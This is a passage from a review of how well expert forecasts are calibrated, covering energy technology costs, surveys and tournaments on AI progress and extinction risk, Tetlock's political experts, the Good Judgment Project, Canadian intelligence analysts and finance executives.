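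The six energy technologies are also not independent. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries respond to many of the same climate policies, so the six provide less evidence than six independent cases would. Even if they had been independent, and each median had been equally likely to be too high or too low, at least five of the medians would have been too high 11% of the time. The transport surveys have a similar weakness, since their 647 observations cover only 167 topics, many of which depend on the same railways, airports and regulators.

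Some further comparisons would help to distinguish a surprise from a bias:

| Comparison | If a shared surprise caused the error | If a bias caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical models that use only data from before the forecast | The models make a similar error | The models make a smaller error |
| New forecasts made after the surprise | Errors fall on both sides of the outcome | Errors stay on the same side |
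| Technologies that the surprise did not affect | Errors fall on both sides | Errors stay on the same side |
| Experts' forecasts for the policy that governments in fact adopted | Close to the outcome | Still wrong in the same direction |

The comparison with models points to both causes. The models' medians were also too high, so the experts probably did face a real surprise. But the models' ranges still contained the outcome much more often, which suggests that the experts' ranges were too narrow. Experts could not have known which policies governments would adopt, but they could have allowed for large changes. The comparison is limited because Meng and colleagues chose their models after the costs were known, even though they started the forecasts from earlier years.

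Later forecasts give some evidence of a lasting bias. The trade publication pv magazine reports that first-quarter forecasts of solar deployment by BloombergNEF, a research company, have averaged about 10% too low since 2011. *Clean technology cost projections* also notes recent findings that many cost projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic. A single surprise cannot explain errors that continue for more than a decade, although a series of new policies might.

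The bias could also be motivational. Gambhir, a researcher interviewed by Quartz, said that experts who predict an 80% fall in cost within ten years risk being "laughed out of the room". If fear of ridicule is the cause, experts should forecast lower costs when they answer anonymously. Researchers could test this without waiting for the outcome by randomly assigning experts to give signed or anonymous forecasts.

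Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues (2019), in *Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight*, checked a forecasting exercise on medical devices five years later and attributed its mistakes to cognitive and motivational biases. Such explanations are easy to find afterwards when a forecast covers the whole path of a technology. With only one outcome for each device, it is hard to rule out that ordinary surprises caused the mistakes.

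### Adding experts on policy

Technology specialists may be poor judges of the policies and markets that determine how far their technology spreads. To address this, Savage, Davis, Fischhoff and Morgan proposed in 2021 a hybrid form of elicitation that combines the judgements of technical experts with those of people who understand public policy and technology adoption. It takes place over several rounds so that each group can take account of the other's views.

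One way to combine such judgements is to split the question. Suppose technical experts give a technology a 60% chance of reaching a cost target if governments support it heavily and a 10% chance otherwise. If policy experts put the chance of heavy support at 30%, the overall probability is

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25.

If the technology reaches the target, analysts can also check whether heavy support came first. The answer gives them some idea of whether the technical or the policy judgement was wrong, which they could not get from a single forecast of 25%.

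In a pilot study by Savage and colleagues, forecasters who were briefed on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than those who received no help. This suggests that people leave such factors out unless prompted, as the availability heuristic would predict. The pilot measured only the width of the ranges, so it does not show that the briefings made the forecasters better calibrated. An irrelevant briefing that made people nervous could also have widened the ranges.

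### Rating a technology's design instead of its cost

Another approach asks experts about a technology's features instead of its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt, 2026) describes this method, which Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. Experts rate how complex each component is and how much manufacturers must customise it for each site or user. Analysts then use the experience rates of existing technologies with similar features to project the cost along an experience curve. Simple, standardised products such as solar panels tend to become cheaper faster than complex, customised ones such as nuclear plants.

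Analysts using this method ask experts about things they can observe now and use past data for the part experts forecast badly. In effect, this provides a base rate for a technology with no cost history of its own. Analysts still have to forecast how much of the technology companies will build, so an unexpected policy can make the projection wrong.

Sievert and colleagues tested the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to produce heat. The projected ranges overlapped actual costs by 83% to 100%. This is encouraging, but the researchers ran the test after the costs were known, and wide ranges overlap more easily than narrow ones. The raters may also have known which technologies had become cheap, which could have influenced their ratings of how simple each technology was. A stricter test would use ratings made before the costs were known and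 compare the width of the ranges as well as their overlap.

Mueller and colleagues have applied a version of this approach to geothermal power, where the outcome is still unknown. They first estimated from 206 conventional plants that costs had risen by about 20% with each doubling of global capacity (90% confidence interval about 3% to 41%). Eleven experts then rated conventional plants and two newer designs, one that fractures the rock to let water flow through it and one that circulates fluid through sealed wells. The experts used a scale from 1 to 6, which the researchers converted to a scale from 1 to 3, with higher ratings implying slower learning.

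The experts rated the complexity of conventional plants at 2.0, the fractured design at 2.5 and the sealed design at 2.4. Their ratings for customisation were closer, at about 2.4 for conventional and fractured systems and 2.2 for sealed ones. Mueller and colleagues conclude that neither new design is likely to become cheaper worldwide as quickly as solar or wind power did, although costs could fall faster in places with uniform geology and an experienced drilling industry, such as parts of the United States.

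The International Energy Agency, by contrast, used expert elicitation in 2024 to project that geothermal costs could fall by up to 80% by 2035. If costs barely fall, the experts will have been too optimistic, which would be evidence against the idea that energy experts are always too pessimistic. It would also support asking experts about design features rather than costs, though geothermal power would add only one outcome to the three in the original test.

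## Expert forecasts of AI progress and AI risk

Nobody has a settled model of how artificial intelligence will develop. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) lists formal models whose median dates for human-level or similarly transformative AI run from 2052 to beyond 3000. Governments and companies therefore rely on expert judgement, as they did for solar prices. Some AI forecasts can be checked within months, an advantage that the 2007 panel on solar prices did not have. Others may never be usefully checked. For example, nobody would be left to check forecasts of human extinction if AI caused it.

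### Asking AI researchers for a date or a probability

Since 2016, Grace and colleagues have surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), drew 352 responses. The 2022 survey drew 738, and the October 2023 survey drew 2,778, about 15% of the people contacted.

In 2023 half the respondents, chosen at random, said how many years it would take for an event to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within certain numbers of years. The researchers also varied the event. They asked 1,714 people when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 people when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Adamczewski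 (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the median answers:

| Median answer in 2023 | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

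The top three rows and the bottom three should describe the same beliefs. Half of one group gave machines at least a 50% chance of doing every task within 20 years, so the other group's median probability for 20 years should have been about 50%. It was 30%, and the median reached 50% only at 40 years. Respondents were randomly assigned to a wording, so the wording must explain the doubling from 20 to 40 years.

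The difference between tasks and occupations is larger. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, and automation of all occupations should be at least as likely by any given date as automation of all tasks. But respondents gave a median probability of 30% for all tasks within 20 years and 2% for all occupations. When Grace and colleagues combined the answers to both wordings, they got a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also produced gaps of more than 60 years.

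Part of this gap may be legitimate, because only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may have brought more obstacles to mind, as the availability heuristic would predict.

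These comparisons show that the answers are incoherent, but not which one is wrong. The 2047 date may be too early, the 2116 date too late, or both may be badly wrong. Respondents also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered during their careers. Extrapolating from those estimates gave a median of 19 years, much closer to the answers about tasks. But this too only tests coherence, and it assumes a constant rate of progress. Even knowing the outcome may not reveal which wording is better, because a wording that prompts earlier dates will look more accurate if progress is fast, regardless of how it affects people's reasoning.

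The headline figure also depends on the analyst's choices. Adamczewski combined tasks and occupations, used medians instead of averages, and got a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. In the original analysis, which averaged probabilities, the 80% date for occupations was 2843. A minority who give almost no chance for centuries can keep the average below 80% for that long, while the median is unaffected by how extreme their answers are.

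Wording affected the questions about catastrophe less. In the 2024 preprint of the survey paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues report that 1,321 people gave an average probability of 16.2% that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another 661 people gave an average of 19.4% that human inability to control AI would cause the same outcome. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more probable. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so it looks like a conjunction fallacy across two groups.

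### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The AI researchers answered a short survey alone. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, gave participants much more time and a reason to argue with each other. The 169 participants were specialists and superforecasters (people picked for their past accuracy on forecasting questions). They answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, some to be resolved within two years and others not until 2100.

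Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The organisers therefore paid participants for persuading others as well as for accuracy, and measured how well each could predict what the others would say.

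The groups disagreed most about AI. Superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts, 2% among nuclear and biological risk experts, and 4.75% among people who study existential risk in general. The samples were small, and the 95% confidence interval for the AI experts' median (0.49% to 10%) slightly overlaps the superforecasters' interval (0.10% to 0.75%).

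Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did little to change either side's views. They think people looked for evidence that confirmed their views when there was little risk of an embarrassing result. As support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. That pattern fits the explanation, but it would also appear if those people were right that the danger is decades away.

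According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute's summary of the tournament, people who gave high risks for AI also tended to give high risks for biological threats and nuclear weapons. Such a strong correlation would be surprising if each forecast rested only on evidence about its own subject, so it is another sign of a general disposition. Selection may also contribute, since people who already fear a catastrophe are more likely to make a career of studying it.

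Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. This is weak evidence that the lower figures are better. Most people assume others think roughly as they do, so anyone with typical views will predict the group well without special insight.

### Probabilities too small to check

The tournament's extinction figures also depend on people being able to express very small probabilities. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment in which Karger and others asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different ways. The answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, roughly the gap between 5% and 1 in 20 million, and were much lower when people saw example odds for other unlikely events.

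The researchers supplied the odds used as examples, so these probably acted as strong anchors. Training in probability may protect specialists to some extent. The effect also can't explain why superforecasters and AI experts disagreed if both groups answered in the same format. But it does make the level of either group's estimate hard to trust, because the two estimates differed by only a factor of eight.

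Scoring would do little to distinguish a 0.38% forecast of human extinction by 2100 from a 3% forecast, even if someone could score them whether or not it happened. If extinction does not happen, their Brier scores are 0.00001 and 0.0009, both close to the perfect score of 0. An analyst would need roughly 100 independent risks of this kind to tell the forecasts apart, and no such set exists. If the true chance of each were 3%, the probability that none happened would be only 5%, compared with 68% if it were 0.38%.

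### The tournament forecasts that have come due

By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions, and it gave the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Both groups had expected AI to advance more slowly than it did, and superforecasters were further out:

| What AI achieved | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
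|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Superforecasters were more accurate than specialists on the climate questions, however. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.60 million from specialists and 0.32 million from superforecasters. Specialists expected more progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts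 more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. General optimism about one's own field would produce both results.

The groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and both beat a sample of educated members of the public by a wide margin. But as individuals they did not beat two trivial rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still did not clearly beat the trend rule.

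### Forecasts of AI from 2025 and 2026

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks experts, superforecasters and the public for new forecasts every month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Of the experts, 63 were computer scientists and the rest came from industry, economics and policy research.

Several of the panel's forecasts were out of date almost immediately. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert in late 2025 expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five of them, which makes the error less dramatic than it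 sounds.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on the survey of April and May 2026. Panellists forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert takes. The starting point was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. A new model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

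Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts by different groups with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

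Todd was also on the panel. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but the score had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Some forecasters did much better on the same test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores a separate survey, whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual result of 40.7%. Forecasts on most of the other tests were also reasonably close, although the median for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 points too low. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that their own prominent scenario of rapid progress was too fast. The quantities they had predicted moved at about 65% of the forecast pace, a figure they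 later revised to about 75%.

Scoring forecasts early also exaggerates how much they underestimate progress. By October 2026, results could already have shown that a forecast for the end of the year was too low, but not that it was too high. Todd thinks his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may be too high, but he will not know until the end of the year. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now. Early scoring cannot explain a miss as large as the one on FrontierMath, though, because no later result can undo it.

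### Slow updating, base rates or a shared surprise

In the psychology of judgement, conservatism means revising a belief too little in response to new evidence. The clearest sign of it among AI researchers is in their forecasts of when AI will solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. In October 2023, researchers expected AI to solve a problem of this kind in 27 years, around 2050. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers, the median forecast was about 2054. The two surveys may have combined answers differently, but a year of rapid progress had not brought the date much closer. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

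LEAP panellists had disagreed widely on the same subject a year earlier. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving such a problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. A field-wide median therefore doesn't show that some experts were much less surprised than others.

Superforecasters do not seem to be especially slow to revise their forecasts. In mid-2025 and again nine months later, LEAP panellists rated on a ten-point scale how much AI would change society by 2040. Among people who answered both times, the average rose by 0.39 points for superforecasters, who had started lower, and by 0.20 for experts. By spring 2026, the superforecasters' median date for human-level AI was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050.

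Reliance on base rates explains the superforecasters' record better. In the tournament, they expected less change in AI and climate technology than specialists did. Expecting little change is usually sensible, because most things change slowly and most dramatic events do not happen, but it fails when a field starts to move faster. The two trivial rules did so well for the same reason that this approach usually works. Todd describes making this mistake in early 2025, when he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Forecasting between two defensible models is reasonable under deep uncertainty, even though it was wrong here. He also treated a rise from 10% to 12% on a test as equivalent to one from 2% to 4%, when a rise from 10% to 20% would have been closer.

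The misses also have a common cause, so they raise the same problem of correlated outcomes as the energy forecasts. If the four AI results in the tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If a single acceleration drove them all, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the probability given to the Olympiad result, the least likely of the four. The four misses together may therefore be little stronger as evidence of bias than the Olympiad miss alone.

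A surprise shared by all forecasters explains the tournament's errors better than the panel's. People who forecast in 2022 had not seen ChatGPT, but the LEAP experts of late 2025 had watched AI beat expectations for three years and their forecasts were still too low. Either progress kept accelerating unpredictably, or many of the experts had not fully accepted the faster trend. Todd's experience favours the second explanation, because he says his forecasts became more accurate once he corrected his mistakes at the end of 2025.

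### Using short-run accuracy to judge long-run risk

In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy over two or three years and their estimates of risk by 2100. Only 38 questions were scored, many of them about the same few developments, so accuracy was measured noisily, which could have hidden a real correlation. Even so, the result gives no reason to trust the high estimates of long-run risk over the low ones, or the reverse.

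Superforecasters underestimated AI progress. How strongly this suggests that they also underestimated the risk depends on why their risk estimates were low. Suppose a forecaster gives very powerful AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2100, and a 1% chance of causing extinction if it does. The total risk is 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' median. If the forecaster became certain that such AI would arrive by 2100, the total would rise only to 1%, a third of the AI experts' figure. This forecaster disagrees with the experts mostly about what powerful AI would do, and AI's scores on mathematics tests provide very little evidence about that.

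More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Specialists gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A similar LEAP question is whether most of its panellists will agree that it exists. Both questions make a vague event scorable by relying on people's judgement of whether it has happened, so an expert can be right about the technology but lose points for mispredicting what Bostrom will say.

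Other questions may never have an agreed answer. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts when computer systems capable of subjective experience would first exist. The median probability was 20% by 2030 and 50% by 2050. Caviola and Saad caution that their sample probably over-represents people who find such systems plausible or important. The participants also expected society to remain divided over whether the systems have experiences. If it does, it may be impossible to tell, even in 2050, whether the forecasts were accurate.

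## Track records in politics, intelligence, weather and finance

Forecasters in politics, intelligence, weather and finance answer the same kind of question many times, so researchers can score hundreds or thousands of their forecasts. Those forecasts provide a firmer test of calibration than a panel's forecast of one price for 2030. But most of these questions resolve within about a year, so they involve less deep uncertainty than long-range forecasts of new technologies.

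### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years running the best-known study of this kind, which he published as a book in 2005. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) counts about 29,000 forecasts by 284 experts, on subjects such as the stability of multi-ethnic states and the risk of war. According to *Expert Political judgment*, Collins's summary of the book, the experts divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or gaining strength at the next election.

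Tetlock's experts typically had a doctorate and about 12 years' experience, yet they barely beat a rule that gave each outcome a one-in-three chance. They did better than undergraduates, but LeCompte notes in a review, *Expert Political Judgment*, that they did about as well as professionals forecasting outside their own field and much worse than formal statistical models. According to a review of Tetlock's later book, *Superforecasting*, about 15% of the events that experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of those they considered certain did not.

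Experts also tended to overestimate the probability of change and underestimate that of the status quo. Availability may be part of the reason. When Tetlock had people imagine scenarios in detail, they judged those scenarios more likely, and their probabilities for all the alternatives could add up to well over 100%. The effect was larger for experts than for non-specialists.

Experts' accuracy varied with their style of thinking, but little with their experience or political outlook. Tetlock called experts who apply one big idea to everything "hedgehogs", and those who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories "foxes". Foxes had better calibration and resolution. Hedgehogs did worst on long-term forecasts in their own field, where they presumably had the most material to defend their big idea.

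Foxes also learned more from their mistakes. When events went against them, they revised their beliefs by 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a theory, and accepts that a coup has a 20% chance if the theory is right and a 60% chance if a rival theory is right. If the coup happens, the expert's confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 57%.

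A typical fox would fall to about 67% and a typical hedgehog only to about 76%. When events went their way, foxes revised by 60% of the required amount and hedgehogs by 80%. Foxes were about equally slow to accept good and bad news, which looks like plain conservatism. Hedgehogs responded four times as strongly to success as to failure, which suggests they were protecting their beliefs.

Tetlock did not try to get the best possible forecasts from these people. He promised them anonymity to secure their cooperation, and there was no contest to win. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, he said that using the book as a reason to ignore experts was a "somewhat dangerous misreading".

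### The Good Judgment Project

IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015 that rewarded accuracy. Five research teams competed on Brier scores, and the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. Its thousands of participants answered hundreds of questions, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. The agency varied the topics to make specialist knowledge matter as little as possible, so the tournament is a better test of general forecasting skill than of expertise in a field.

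The project randomly assigned people to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. The training covered base rates, averaging several estimates and avoiding overconfidence. Tetlock and colleagues credit training with an improvement of about 10%, and teamwork or prediction markets with another 10%. Recruiting and keeping better forecasters gave the project an advantage of about 10% over its rivals. The largest gain, 35%, came from combining forecasts with a formula that made their average more extreme, instead of simply averaging them.

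Each year the project also put its top 2% of forecasters, the superforecasters, into elite teams. Their scores did not slip back towards the average the following year, as they should have if the forecasters had merely been lucky. However, the project did not assign people to this group at random, so their later results combine talent, good teammates and perhaps the encouragement of being called superforecasters.

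### Bias, information and noise

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, asked why these methods worked. They illustrate their BIN model with forecasters who predict whether two tosses of a fair coin will both come up heads:

| Forecaster | Forecast of two heads | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | Always 25% | 0.19 |
| Also sees the first toss | 0% after tails, 50% after heads | 0.13 |
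| Wrongly thinks heads has a 60% chance | Always 36% | 0.20 |
| Mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one | 0% after tails, 50% after heads | 0.25 |

The second forecaster has information, the third is biased and the fourth is noisy. The second and fourth make each forecast as often as each other, so we can tell which of them has information only by comparing their forecasts with the outcomes.

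For real events, the model assumes that an event happens when the total of all relevant evidence, *E*, is above zero. A forecaster has an impression of that total, *J*. Both follow bell curves, and *E* has a variance of 1. Then

bias = mean(*J*) − mean(*E*)

information = covariance(*J*, *E*)

noise = variance(*J*) − covariance(*J*, *E*).

Information runs from 0 for someone who knows nothing to 1 for someone who knows everything. Satopää and colleagues applied the model to forecasts made 30 days before each question was resolved:

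| Comparison | Brier score | Gain from less bias | Gain from more information | Gain from less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, for people working alone | 0.21 to 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training, for teams | 0.18 to 0.16 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Teamwork, for trained people | 0.19 to 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecaster teams instead of ordinary trained teams | 0.14 to 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

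The gains are percentages of the comparison group's predicted score, so they do not exactly match the changes in actual scores. Noise reduction accounts for the largest share in every row. The designers meant the training to remove biases, but nearly all its benefit came from making people more consistent. Only teamwork clearly reduced bias, perhaps because team members were told to question one another. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by the same researchers, found that simple averaging also works almost entirely by reducing noise.

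However, these results depend on the definition of bias. Satopää and colleagues count only probabilities that are consistently too high or too low as bias. They class overconfidence as noise, because random error makes forecasts too extreme, whereas psychologists usually call it a bias. Some of the gain that Satopää and colleagues attribute to less noise may therefore come from reduced overconfidence, which the trainers intended.

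The bias that the model did find was the one Tetlock had seen in his experts, who expected too much change. Change occurred in about 19% of the events. The model's estimates for untrained people working alone imply an average forecast probability of change of about 38%. If these people had no bias but just as much noise, the average would still be about 26%, because noise raises the average of low probabilities. An organisation that saw only the average forecast would blame bias for the whole gap between 19% and 38%.

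Superforecasters had little bias 30 days before a question closed but gave change too low a probability in the last days. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the forecasters were trying to win. Someone who believes an event has a 5% chance but reports 0.5% will get a slightly better score 95% of the time. The expected score is worse, but a person who cares mainly about coming first may take the risk.

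### Canadian intelligence analysts

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied 1,514 forecasts that intelligence analysts had made as part of their normal work. The fifteen analysts covered the Middle East and Africa for Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat and wrote the forecasts between March 2005 and December 2011. Internal drafts gave each forecast a numerical probability, such as a one in ten chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Two outside specialists judged whether the events had happened, and agreed on 90% of the 50 cases that both checked.

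The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, with a Brier score of 0.074. Their calibration errors were mostly due to underconfidence, so events they gave a 75% chance happened more often than that. Treating every 75% as 90%, every 90% as certain, and so on down the scale would have cut the average calibration error from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. Mandel and Barnes chose this correction using the same forecasts they tested it on, and they advise other agencies to study their own records before copying it.

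Underconfidence was greater for hard questions than for easy ones, the opposite of the usual laboratory result. It was also greater on the questions that mattered most to policy. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts follow a professional norm of caution because they must defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical clients.

Mandel and Barnes acknowledge in Policy Options that high accuracy also leaves little room for overconfidence. If people are right 94% of the time, their average confidence can be at most six points too high, but up to 44 points too low.

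The Canadian forecasts may owe some of their accuracy to wording. Suppose an analyst knows only that 10% of situations change, and writes half of the forecasts as "this will change", at 10%, and half as "this will stay the same", at 90%. The forecasts will be on the right side of 50% in 90% of cases and have a Brier score of 0.09. By a standard measure, they will explain 64% of the variance in outcomes, even though the analyst has no idea which situations will change. The Canadian forecasts also mixed statements that something would happen with statements that it would not. They explained 76% of the variance, compared with about 20% for the best of Tetlock's experts. Satopää and colleagues avoided this problem by rewording every question so that "yes" meant change.

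Some evidence suggests that the analysts had real skill. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at separating events that happened from those that did not. For a randomly chosen pair of one event that happened and one that did not, senior analysts gave the higher probability to the event that happened about 95% of the time, compared with 91% for junior analysts. A larger study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts, of which researchers could score 2,013. The forecasts used words such as "likely", which the researchers converted to numbers. The study again found good calibration with some underconfidence, and found no support for the idea that the calibration was good mainly because the topics were easy.

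### Finance chiefs

Chief financial officers have a much worse record. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, collected 13,346 forecasts from 40 quarterly surveys of US finance executives between June 2001 and March 2011. The executives forecast the return on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, over the next year. They also gave a range, judging that the return had a 10% chance of falling below it and a 10% chance of rising above it. These 80% ranges contained the actual return 36.3% of the time. Even in the calm market from mid-2003 to late 2006, the figure was only 59%.

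This evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests. The respondents in each survey were all predicting the same return, and the surveys cover only about ten separate years, including the financial crisis. In early 2008, for example, none of the 280 executives who answered gave a range that contained the outcome.

But the ranges were clearly too narrow even without considering what happened in those years. They were 14.5 percentage points wide on average, whereas the middle 80% of one-year returns from 1950 to 2011, which the executives could easily have looked up, spanned 42.2 points. More than half the ranges implied a market less volatile than in the calmest year of that period.

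Ben-David and colleagues also tested whether poor numeracy explained the narrow ranges by asking executives how many years it would take to turn $1 into $1 million by doubling it every year. Just over half answered within a year of the correct figure, 20, and those who were further off did not give narrower market ranges. But executives who gave narrow market ranges also tended to give narrow ranges for the returns on their own companies' projects. A Japanese study that Ben-David and colleagues cite found that chief executives' ranges for their own stock market also had a hit rate of 36.3%.

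Experience helped executives very little. In *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020) followed individual executives through 14,800 forecasts up to 2018. The average forecast and the average return were both about 5%, so the executives were neither optimistic nor pessimistic overall. But in the surveys after mid-2011, their forecast ranges contained the outcome only 24% of the time.

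Executives' ranges started at an average width of 12.3 points, and when the return fell outside an executive's range, the next range was about 2 points wider. At that pace, an executive would need 14 misses to reach the historical width of about 40 points, but the adjustment shrank from 3 points after the first miss to nothing by the ninth. Executives whose ranges started out narrowest adjusted least. Boutros and colleagues show that a rational learner who started out very sure that the market was calm would behave much like this, so a large bias can last a whole career even when people learn from evidence.

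Memory may be another obstacle. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied managers who repeatedly competed for rewards and learned their ranking each time. The managers still overestimated their future rankings and remembered their past results as better than they had been. Tetlock's experts similarly recalled giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events that later happened.

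Finance professionals can still show skill when forecasting in their own field. Bao, Corgnet and colleagues (2022), in *Financial Forecasting in the Lab and the Field*, compared Japanese financial analysts with students from an elite university. The analysts did no better overall on three laboratory tasks that involved extending unlabelled series of numbers or prices. They did better at forecasting the Nikkei, Japan's main share index, three to four weeks ahead, when they could use their knowledge and their usual tools. An artificial task would have missed this advantage. But the study compared accuracy, and more accurate forecasters may still give ranges that are too narrow, as McKenzie and colleagues found with technology professionals.

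### Feedback, repetition and accountability

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration, and Mandel and Barnes cite a 1984 review by Murphy and Winkler among the evidence. A forecaster who gives a chance of rain every day sees more outcomes in two weeks than a finance chief forecasting annual returns sees in a decade. Both cases fit Kahneman and Klein's view that skill depends on a regular environment and prompt feedback. The Canadian analysts fit it less well, because they were well calibrated without any systematic scoring of their forecasts.

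| Forecasters | When they learn the outcome | Who notices a mistake | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock's experts | After months or years | Nobody, as they are anonymous | Overconfident |
| Good Judgment Project | Usually within months | Organisers and teammates | Slightly overconfident |
| Canadian analysts | Usually within a year, without scores | Managers and clients | Underconfident |
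| Weather forecasters | Within days | The public | Good |
| Finance chiefs, on the stock market | After a year | Nobody outside the survey | Very overconfident |

Differences in accountability fit this pattern better than differences in feedback. The two most overconfident groups had nothing to lose from a wrong answer, while the analysts had to defend their forecasts. But managers also reviewed every one of the analysts' forecasts, and colleagues often contributed. Review could have removed noise and extreme judgements even if the analysts had felt no pressure.

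The questions differed in form too. Finance chiefs gave ranges, while everyone else in the table mostly gave probabilities for stated events. In the laboratory experiment by Seaver and colleagues, people were far less overconfident when they gave probabilities than when they gave ranges. The finance chiefs might therefore look much better if researchers asked them for the chance of a return below −10%, and the Canadian analysts might look worse if they had to give ranges for oil prices or refugee numbers. The difference between these professions could be partly due to question format until someone tests one group with both kinds of question.

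### Which forecasts get a score

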